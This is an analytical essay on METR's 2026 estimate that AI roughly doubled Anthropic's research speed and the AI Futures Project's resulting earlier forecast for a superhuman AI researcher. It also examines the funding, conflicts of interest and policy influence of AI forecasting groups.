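The evidence behind the November revision came from inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held around 15 interviews. It also had internal figures on test scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI agents. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

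METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its AIs about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true multiple near 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies to "well-specified" tasks, which have clear instructions and a checkable result.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or about two years of progress in one. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

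Unreleased models also affect the estimates. Anthropic finished training three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express. An earlier estimate, published with the Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. Someone who saw only released models could reasonably have concluded that Claude Mythos Preview was a single large jump on an otherwise unchanged trend.

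METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, before AI's contribution grew. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them and did little research entirely on its own. METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithms, data or computing power would stop progress in the following 12 months. But its view of these limits had changed several times during the assessment, and it wasn't confident in the result.

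Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them, but it acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed about it even with access to the full evidence.

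The companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compares what Anthropic published in August with what it knew. METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Forecasters who relied on the public wording therefore had a less alarming picture than Anthropic did.

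### From a doubling of speed to 1.7x

Lifland and colleagues needed to separate AI's contribution from the rest, because their model forecasts AI-attributable acceleration. If total progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the change on a logarithmic scale, AI's part is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. This matches their figure of 1.7x. The same calculation shows how much depends on METR's two rough estimates:

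| Total acceleration | AI's part, if it caused half | AI's part, if it caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.14x | 1.23x |
| 2x | 1.41x | 1.74x |
| 3x | 1.73x | 2.41x |

The August model gave a less than 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7x. An acceleration of 1.2x or 1.4x would have been less surprising. Lifland and colleagues called the METR report their biggest reason for revising the forecast, and published within five days because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors but thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

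### The November methods

They used five simple extrapolations, and then filtered the runs of their existing model.

| Method | Forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
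| Tom Davidson's toy model of a software-only explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only model runs with 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research-taste method assumes that progress continues at its recent speed, and estimates when AI's taste will match that of the best researcher. The forecasters allow for uncertainty about the inputs in only one of the two dates. This is the most informative of the simple methods because it reaches 2027 without assuming any further feedback.

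The staff-report method extends an exponential trend and gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think this date could be too early, because staff may exaggerate their gains, or too late, because an exponential curve leaves out the effect of further automation.

For the third method, the group used a graph from Anthropic. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Benjamin Todd, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extended this trend and projected that Claude would lead the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of the year. Leading a task under human supervision is still some way short of replacing the researchers, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate.

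The index method extends a recent trend in which each additional point has brought a larger gain in uplift than the one before. If the staff's reports are accurate, this gives December 2027. If AI wasn't helping meaningfully a year ago, it gives July, because AI's contribution must then have grown faster to reach its present level.

Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in about a year, but it assumes that a software-only explosion happens, so it is little help in judging whether one will.

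Filtering starts with many runs of the AI Futures Model, each using inputs drawn at random from the forecasters' ranges. The group discarded the runs that didn't match the 1.7x estimate for November 2026 and took the median date of the rest. Unlike the simple methods, filtering accounts for how further automation changes the speed of progress. When the group also required an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026, the forecast moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth between May and November.

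In the median surviving run, AI also had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Halstead gave some evidence for this in the August update, citing preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. It is less clear whether AI has comparable taste in open-ended research.

Filtering has two weaknesses. First, the surviving runs come from the tail of a model that has just failed a test. If the model's equations are wrong, those runs may produce the right number for the wrong reason. Second, filtering treats METR's estimate as certain. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that the true acceleration is at least 1.7x, and thinks METR would report what it did half the time if this were true and 5% of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, the forecaster should raise that probability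 to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.048), or about 29%, whereas filtering in effect raises it to 100%.

Besides filtering, the group used simpler methods, most of which also gave 2027. But those methods share much of their evidence, including Anthropic's internal figures, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

Cotra reached an even more dramatic result by assuming that the acceleration compounds. In a simple version of her reasoning, speed doubles each time the company completes another two years' worth of progress at the old rate. The last two years' worth took 12 months, so the next would take six months, the one after that three, and so on, and the total would never exceed another year. She calls this a naive extrapolation, and it fails if diminishing returns or a shortage of chips keeps the speed from doubling each time. She also thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments, so her forecast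 and theirs are not independent.

### Behind the scenario but moving faster

In August the group estimated that real progress was running at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. In November it estimated that acceleration attributable to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These estimates can both be true because most of the August measures track how far AI has advanced, while acceleration describes how fast it is advancing now.

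Suppose the scenario predicted 19 months' worth of progress by now, measured at the old rate, and only 15 months' worth has happened. If actual progress now adds 1.7 months' worth each month and the scenario's adds 1.4, the gap would close in about 13 months. In *AI 2027*, however, progress speeds up sharply during 2027, so actual progress would have to keep accelerating too.

The capabilities have also arrived in a different order than in the scenario, where research speeds up because AI agents complete long projects with little help. At Anthropic, most of the speedup seems to have come from people using AI as an assistant. Time horizons can therefore be behind the scenario while uplift is ahead of it. The comparison also covers acceleration only at Anthropic, whereas the August grades drew on several companies.

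The size of the lead is uncertain even if the 1.7x figure is right. The corresponding multiplier for algorithms, 2.4, falls between the scenario's figures for the end of 2026 and January 2027, which suggests a lead closer to two months than five. Uplift is also hard to measure, which partly explains the large swing since its poor grade in February.

### Objections to the November revision

Naam objects that the forecasters are extrapolating from the wrong kind of task. He argues that people had to use benchmarks when no other data existed, but can now use data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI can complete has fallen further behind both the *AI 2027* forecast and extensions of METR's trend.

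This is strong evidence against forecasts based on time horizons. It is weaker evidence against the November revision, which is based mostly on estimates of how fast research is going. But a Superhuman AI Researcher also has to do the messy work. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, so its finding does not show whether AI is improving equally fast at other tasks. Comparable task data from Anthropic would show whether the two companies differ.

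Fast growth in spending isn't enough to explain the acceleration, which other critics attribute to money. If computing power triples every year, and each tripling adds the same number of points to a capability index, the index rises at a steady rate. It speeds up only if computing power starts to grow faster or something else changes. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration. Other contributions, such as more chips for experiments, remain possible, and METR's guess of 80% allows for them but doesn't measure them precisely.

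The old rate may also be a poor baseline. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph, where the recent trend is 29 points a year. That is 1.9 times the old rate, which implies an old rate of about 15 points a year. But METR thought Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. If it was, and the normal rate was 20 points a year, the recent trend would be only 1.45 times the normal rate.

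dprkay suspected that Claude Mythos Preview, which belongs to a new and larger class of model, had produced a one-off jump. The data fitted well with such a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, but this version keeps some acceleration. If AI caused 80% of it, AI's part is about 1.5x. That is still a large effect, but a forecast that extends it should give later dates than one based on 1.7x.

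Mowshowitz, by contrast, made only minor changes to his forecast because he thought the acceleration had been obvious for some time. He thought anyone who made a major revision had previously made a mistake. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks earlier, had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. He was surprised that METR was surprised, and noted that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

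The warning signs began earlier. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Wunan quotes a commenter who thought Anthropic's staff surveys, taken at face value, would mean that even *AI 2027* had underestimated progress, but who suspected the figures were inflated.

Mowshowitz is partly right. The Opus 5.5 estimate came out after the August forecast, so it isn't evidence that the forecast was careless at the time. But the group should have moved its dates in response before November, and updating roughly quarterly lets such evidence accumulate until one report seems to change everything. The METR assessment was still important because outsiders had until then relied mainly on Anthropic's word for the speed-up, and Anthropic has an interest in describing its products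 as powerful.

### Developments since 10 November

According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will provide its own analysis of how fast it is progressing and whether it has crossed the threshold in its safety policy. He thinks METR's findings show that AI alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training, but that progress could accelerate further by default. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the information Anthropic withheld.

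On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of publicly available models. It found that these models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that measuring them is becoming harder. The focus on public models matters because the November forecast relied heavily on models that outsiders can't test. Jurkovic, who co-wrote the April 2025 timelines forecast, also contributed to the study, so the circle of people producing the evidence and the forecasts remains small.

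### Tests of good updating

Forecasters who expect the next piece of evidence to raise their probability for an event, on average, should raise it now. Their current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, if a forecaster gives a milestone 40%, and there is a 25% chance of a report that would raise this to 70%, the absence of such a report must lower it to 30%, because 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%.

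This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as an Automated Coder by the end of 2027, but not to the median date of a milestone. Suppose a milestone always has a 10% chance of arriving in the next year. The median is then 6.6 years away, and the median date moves one year later with every year that passes without the milestone. This drift isn't a forecasting mistake, because it is balanced by the small chance each year that the milestone arrives. It is therefore normal for a forecast date for AGI to move somewhat later.

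The group's three moves earlier in 2026 went against this drift. Three moves in the same direction aren't much evidence of a bias, since that would happen a quarter of the time if each move were equally likely to go either way. Kokotajlo's August forecast gives a more specific reason for concern. He assumed slower growth in uplift than the adjusted staff surveys implied, and three months later the evidence surprised him by pointing towards faster growth. A forecaster who repeatedly adjusts only partway to a new trend will keep moving in the same direction if the trend holds.

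A forecaster can also overreact. If the forecasts are well calibrated and the question eventually resolves, the expected sum of the squared changes in probability is p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. Starting from 20%, this is 0.16. Lifland's August figures put the chance of an Automated Coder arriving by the end of 2027 between 10% and 50%. By November it had to be above 50%, because a Superhuman AI Researcher also counts as an Automated Coder. If he moved from 20% to 55%, the squared change is about 0.12, or three-quarters of the movement expected over the life of the question. One important report can justify one large revision, but if his estimate fell back to 20% and rose again, he would probably be overreacting.

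Large surprises should also be rare, with an outcome given a 4% chance occurring about once in 25 tries. One such surprise doesn't prove that a model is bad, since with ten independent quantities there is about a 34% chance of at least one (1 − 0.96¹⁰). But acceleration drives the AI Futures Model's forecast of everything after automated coding, so a miss there matters more than a miss on, say, a company's valuation. To find out how often the model fails, the group could publish its probabilities for a fixed list of measurements before each update and score all of them afterwards, including those with unsurprising results.

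## Funding, independence and influence

The AI Futures Project gets most of its funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and from a major individual donor whom the project doesn't name on its website. Funders can affect what the public reads without interfering in any forecast, because they decide which forecasters can afford to work full time.

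### Grants and budgets

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists $505,000 for the AI Futures Project in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $2,035,000, of which $500,000 is a matching pledge that depends on other donors contributing. SFF had already awarded $95,000 of the other $1,535,000, which probably explains why the AI Futures Project reported a grant of $1.44 million in September 2025.

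The group also reported $3.05 million from private donors. It had said it needed $1.9–4.7 million to hire up to five people and continue until the end of 2026, and it raised close to the upper figure. Excluding the matching pledge, these gifts and the two SFF grants total about $5.1 million, 40% of it from Tallinn. SFF expected to give out $20–40 million in 2026 and planned to announce its recommendations in the autumn.

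On an older version of its website, the AI Futures Project described itself as "funded entirely by charitable donations and grants". This description excludes consulting fees but not gifts from people who work at AI companies. The website has no stated policy on such gifts. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made what he called a token donation in 2025. He thought the scenario in *AI 2027* was substantially faster than his own forecast but "scarily plausible".

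METR has a stricter rule that bars donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. It also takes no money from the companies themselves, although they give it large amounts of free model use. Its many funders include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), people from the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations and the AI Security Institute. SFF recommended $548,000 for METR in 2025, of which $428,000 was a matching pledge.

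Epoch AI depends far more on one funder. It publishes every donation of $70,000 or more, and the published amounts total about $50 million since June 2022. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave $47.8 million (96%) of this, including a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. Open Philanthropy also made several grants to the Forecasting Research Institute.

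Forethought received a much smaller SFF recommendation in 2025, $103,000. *Forethought has room for more funding*, written while the group was hiring, suggested that it might want to make more job offers than it could pay for.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses grants

SFF relies on "recommenders", who evaluate the applicants. In both 2024 and 2025 it had twelve: six on a Main Track and three each on tracks named Fairness and Freedom. The procedure has roughly five steps:

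1. Each recommender estimates how valuable each additional dollar would be to each applicant.
2. The recommenders discuss the applicants and adjust their estimates.
3. Tallinn makes similar estimates of how much he wants to defer to each recommender.
4. Software combines all these estimates into grants. It also creates an artificial recommender by averaging everyone's estimates.
5. Tallinn can make final adjustments.

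As a simplified example, suppose a recommender has $1 million to divide between two groups. The first dollar is worth 10 points at group A and 5 at group B, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero once a group has received $1 million. The best split gives A about $667,000 and B about $333,000, because another dollar would then be worth about 3.3 points at either group. B gets a third of the money although the recommender thinks its first dollar does half as much good as A's.

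An applicant can do well in this system with only a few enthusiastic supporters. In 2024, 70% of the AI Futures Project's recommended funding came from the three-person Freedom Track. The six-person Main Track contributed only $71,000 that year, but $1.53 million the next. Needing only a few supporters helps unusual projects that a committee might reject, but it also means that a handful of people can keep a forecasting group funded.

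Some of the recommenders have close ties to the field they are funding. Scott Alexander was a Main Track recommender in 2024 and then co-wrote *AI 2027*. The track's 2025 recommenders included Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project used to work. SFF publishes totals for each track, not for each recommender, so outsiders can't tell who favoured which group.

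According to Longterm Wiki, SFF's total funding rose from $2 million in 2019 to $35 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* calculates that 86% of the 2025 money went to work on AI. The recipients include groups that write or collect forecasts, supply data for them, or publish discussion of them.

| Recipient | What it does | 2024 | 2025, including matching pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Writes scenarios and forecasts | $505,000 | $2,035,000 |
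| Forethought | Studies the intelligence explosion | – | $103,000 |
| Metaculus | Collects forecasts | – | $750,000 |
| METR | Tests AI systems | $204,000 | $548,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs the forum LessWrong | $513,500 | $1,311,000 |
| Tarbell | Supports journalism about AI | $520,000 | $783,000 |
| MIRI | Campaigns against building superintelligence | $54,000 | $1,607,000 |

### Former employers, shares and a hedge fund

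Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing about $2 million in OpenAI shares when he left the company in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement that would have stopped him criticising it. According to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, OpenAI backed down after a public outcry and let him keep the shares. If he still has them, they are probably worth much more now, because OpenAI's valuation has risen.

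Such a stake could bias a forecast towards early dates, because investors pay more for a company that seems close to AGI. But Kokotajlo calls for a halt to the work that makes the shares valuable, and his willingness to lose them suggests that money isn't his main motive. His former job may be a greater source of bias. People who expected AGI soon were more likely to join OpenAI, and someone who resigned because he distrusted the company might also overestimate how recklessly it will behave.

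Jonas Vollmer, whose investment firm bought an early stake in Anthropic, was the group's chief operating officer in 2025 but is not on its current staff list. He worked on communications and operations, so he had less influence on the forecasts than the researchers did, but he had a financial interest in how the public saw AI companies.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose hedge fund invests on the thesis of *Situational Awareness*, has the most direct financial interest of the forecasters discussed here. He disclosed the investment firm when he published the essay in 2024. If readers believe him and buy the same shares, he profits before anyone knows whether AGI will arrive by 2027. Unlike most forecasters, he also loses money if he is badly wrong. But a fund manager has to earn a return within a few years, so the fund's results are better evidence about his forecast of spending than about his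 forecast of AGI. He gave Epoch AI $200,000 in January 2025 to pilot a new benchmark.

### Epoch AI's work for OpenAI

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, a mathematics test that several forecasts use to measure progress. Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score for its o3 model. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known that OpenAI was involved.

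Tamay Besiroglu, then one of Epoch AI's leaders, replied that the contract had prevented the group from disclosing the partnership earlier. He admitted that the group should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was holding back a separate set that OpenAI hadn't seen.

Access to the answers could make a company's scores too high, and forecasts that extend those scores would then predict advances too early. The best checks are results on the unseen problems and results from companies without that access. The delay in disclosure mattered because readers of the first o3 results didn't know they needed to check.

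Epoch AI now lists its work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but not what each company paid. When choosing partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes, and it promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements. It also invests some of its money in chip and AI companies, and justifies this by saying the investments will pay off in the futures where its work matters most. This is a reasonable hedge for a charity, but it gives Epoch a financial interest in the growth it measures.

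Sceptics of an early intelligence explosion have conflicts of interest too. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubted a fast takeoff, left Epoch AI in 2025 with Besiroglu to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work. Mechanize could suffer if governments came to see rapid automation as an emergency.

### Funders who expect early AGI

A funder can skew the published forecasts even if every forecaster is honest. Suppose 20 equally skilled forecasters each give a different median year for AGI, from 2028 to 2047. The group's median falls between 2037 and 2038. If a funder who worries about early AGI supports only the five forecasters with the earliest dates, and only those five publish, the published median is 2030.

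Selection by funders is a more plausible problem for the AI Futures Project than a donor dictating a date. In December 2025, three months after reporting its largest grants, the project moved its forecast dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier again. The April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" But these revisions don't correct for selection, because forecasters who expected AGI much later may never have received a grant.

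Some funders have also invested in the AI companies. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Tallinn had led its first large funding round and that the investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports most of Coefficient Giving's grants. In a post on X, the critic Kevin Bass (2026) alleges that these investments make METR and other safety groups part of an "Anthropic Network". According to Bass, the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz put into the Good Ventures Foundation rose in value from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Bass argues that the network needs Anthropic to survive and the public to keep worrying about AI.

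The shares give an important funder a reason to want Anthropic to succeed, but Bass's conclusion that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" doesn't follow. METR's published list of funders includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, though the list is incomplete and can't rule out indirect support. His argument applies better to Epoch AI, which gets nearly all its donations from Coefficient Giving. But Epoch AI makes no policy recommendations and has published some of the best-known arguments against a fast takeoff, the opposite of what he would predict.

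It's also unclear which findings a shareholder would welcome. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed could attract investors, but it could also lead to regulation.

### Reliance on company data

Forecasters need information that only AI companies have, and the companies decide who gets it. A group that wants access again has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company that granted it. The company also chooses when to grant access. In a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic began the process with METR because the company expected progress to keep accelerating. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

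Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes several conflicts of interest that METR disclosed. During the project, Anthropic offered a job to one of the report's co-authors, who declined it. METR has since changed its policy, and anyone in that position would now have to withdraw. No METR employee held Anthropic shares at the time, but METR had acknowledged in May that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. A METR staff member told the magazine that the group considers it extremely important to minimise such pressures, so it refuses the companies' money and tries to be open about the terms of its work.

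Free use of AI models is a subtler form of dependence. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains that several companies give METR free access to their models for research, even when it isn't evaluating them. If a company withdrew this access, METR would have to pay for it or do less research.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, so having access hasn't kept METR silent. The larger problem for forecasters is that they saw one company's evidence first, without its most informative parts. Later in November, OpenAI published richer data about its own research. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one, though its researchers still considered AI's help valuable. The AI Futures Project's forecast might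 have moved less if OpenAI's results had come out first.

OpenAI was studying itself, so its result also needs outside checking. Anthropic has promised to give six METR staff members access similar to an employee's, but it can set the terms. Anthropic has compared such evaluators to bank examiners, but bank examiners don't depend on the bank's permission.

### A small field

Many of the people who produce, fund and review these forecasts know one another. Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Christiano was also head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026 and still advises it (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He was speaking only for himself when he called for a slowdown in his November lectures.

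The AI Futures Project recruits from the same circle. Its managing director came from Constellation, an AI safety research centre, and its chief of staff had worked at EA Funds, a grantmaker for the effective altruism movement. Brendan Halstead attended MATS, a training programme for safety researchers that SFF also supports. In August the group cited a private estimate of uplift by Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research. METR now lists him on its staff.

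Some reviewers have also had roles in funding. Benjamin Todd, who has called *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of its period, was an SFF recommender in 2024, on the same track as Alexander. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has assessed much of the AI Futures Project's work in his newsletter, was a recommender in 2024 and 2025. These roles don't show that either man's reviews were biased, but they are relevant to whether the two count as outside judges. SFF also looks for recommenders within the community, and asked for suggestions on LessWrong before its 2026 round.

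Closeness helps criticism in some ways. People who share a forum read one another's models carefully, as titotal did with the *AI 2027* timelines models. They also disagree in public. After the November revision, Zvi Mowshowitz worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

Critics inside the field mostly argue about parameters. They might dispute whether a doubling takes four months or seven, while agreeing that automated research could lead to superintelligence and that superintelligence could kill everyone. Someone who rejects those premises, such as an economist who expects slow adoption, has less reason to spend weeks checking the code. The published criticism can therefore cover the details thoroughly while leaving the most important assumptions largely unexamined.

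### Influence on officials

The best-known sign of influence on an official comes from Vice President JD Vance's interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in May 2025. Vance said he had read the paper by one of Douthat's earlier guests, apparently referring to Kokotajlo and *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He had evidently taken the subject seriously, but his answer doesn't show that the scenario changed any policy.

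In November 2025, after Kokotajlo and his colleagues had moved their dates later, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, complained that they should change the title of *AI 2027* instead of leaving the correction to a footnote. His complaint partly confused the most likely year with the median. Still, he had a point about the title, since most officials will remember the year on the cover and few will read about the probability distribution.

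The group also tries to reach officials directly. By September 2025 it had run about 35 tabletop exercises and planned several in Washington for senior officials, possibly expanding to hundreds of participants. It reported that two participants had since changed careers. It also offered the exercises to AI companies, and named Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, among those who had reacted positively to *AI 2027*. About a million people had visited the scenario's website.

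Forethought similarly says that its research has contributed to AI companies' plans, changed the list of top problems at the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, and helped bring about a venture capital fund focused on safety. Its *2025 Fundraiser* includes plans for further work with companies on safeguards against using AI to seize power.

These are mostly the groups' own accounts, written for potential donors, and they are better evidence that the forecasts got attention than that they changed decisions. Stronger evidence of influence would be a law or company policy whose drafters credited a forecast. In September 2026, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI and signed only a voluntary accord with the companies, which suggests that the forecasts had little influence on his administration.

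### Marketing and the race with China

Critics argue that a forecast of imminent superintelligence works as free advertising for AI companies, even if the forecaster means it as a warning. An investor who reads that one company may soon control the most powerful technology in history might want to own part of that company. At least one AI company sees some value in the idea, since Anthropic has raised the prospect of dramatic acceleration with potential investors.

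The forecasters can reply that they recommend a halt, which would cost the companies a great deal of revenue. This is good evidence about their intentions but doesn't answer the criticism, because a reader can accept the forecast and ignore the recommendation. The effect is probably modest, because the companies' chief executives were already predicting AGI soon and investors can see the companies' revenue.

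The second criticism is that such forecasts speed up an AI race. In *AI 2027*, competition with China gives the American government a reason to keep developing AI. Aschenbrenner went further and argued that the United States should protect its lead. Vance's answer about a pause shows that an official can take the danger seriously and still conclude that slowing down is too risky.

Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that *AI 2027* is "not a recommendation or exhortation", and their later *AI 2040* proposes a deal with China instead. A warning about a race has to describe one, but it can make clear that the winning country still loses control of its AI, as *AI 2027* does.

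Publishing a forecast can make it less likely to come true, as well as more likely. For example, a milestone might have a 50% chance of arriving by a given date without a government slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 10%, the milestone's overall probability is 46%. If the forecast alarms officials enough to raise the chance of a slowdown to 40%, that probability falls to 34%. The forecaster would then look overconfident because the forecast had influenced officials. Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown partly avoid this problem, but they don't account for the opposite effect, in which publication makes companies spend more and move faster.

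### Forecasting while campaigning for a pause

The post that announced the November 2026 forecast also called for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. The AI Futures Project's fundraising page offers policy recommendations alongside its scenarios. An earlier date makes a pause seem more urgent, so the group has an obvious motive to publish one. Its leaders also have strong feelings about the outcome. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction at about 70% on the current path, and he wrote in November that he was "scared, sad, and angry".

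The motive doesn't show that the group's campaign came before its forecasts. Someone who sincerely expects a dangerous technology next year will want to stop it, and accepting forecasts only from unconcerned people would introduce its own bias. The group's handling of results that weaken its case is better evidence. In 2025 it moved its forecast dates later, knowing that opponents would use this against it, and it chose the less flattering of its average grades for *AI 2027*. In August 2026 it also published a model that made the acceleration it inferred three months later look very unlikely. A group intent on raising the alarm would probably not have published that model.

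This is fairly good evidence against deliberate distortion, but weaker evidence against unconscious bias, which could affect the dozens of inputs that the forecasters choose by judgement. Epoch AI avoids the problem by refusing to lobby or recommend policies, though it does paid work for the companies whose progress it measures. The AI Futures Project lists no such contracts, but the same few researchers make its forecasts and develop its policy proposals.

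That combination has already affected its schedule. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* appeared in mid-August partly because the team had been busy with *AI 2040* and a proposal for domestic regulation. The November update, which moved the forecast dates much earlier, appeared within five days of METR's report. Urgent news is a legitimate reason to hurry, but if the team publishes alarming revisions sooner than others, the public will usually hear those first. Fixed publication dates, with extra updates for large changes in either direction, would prevent this.
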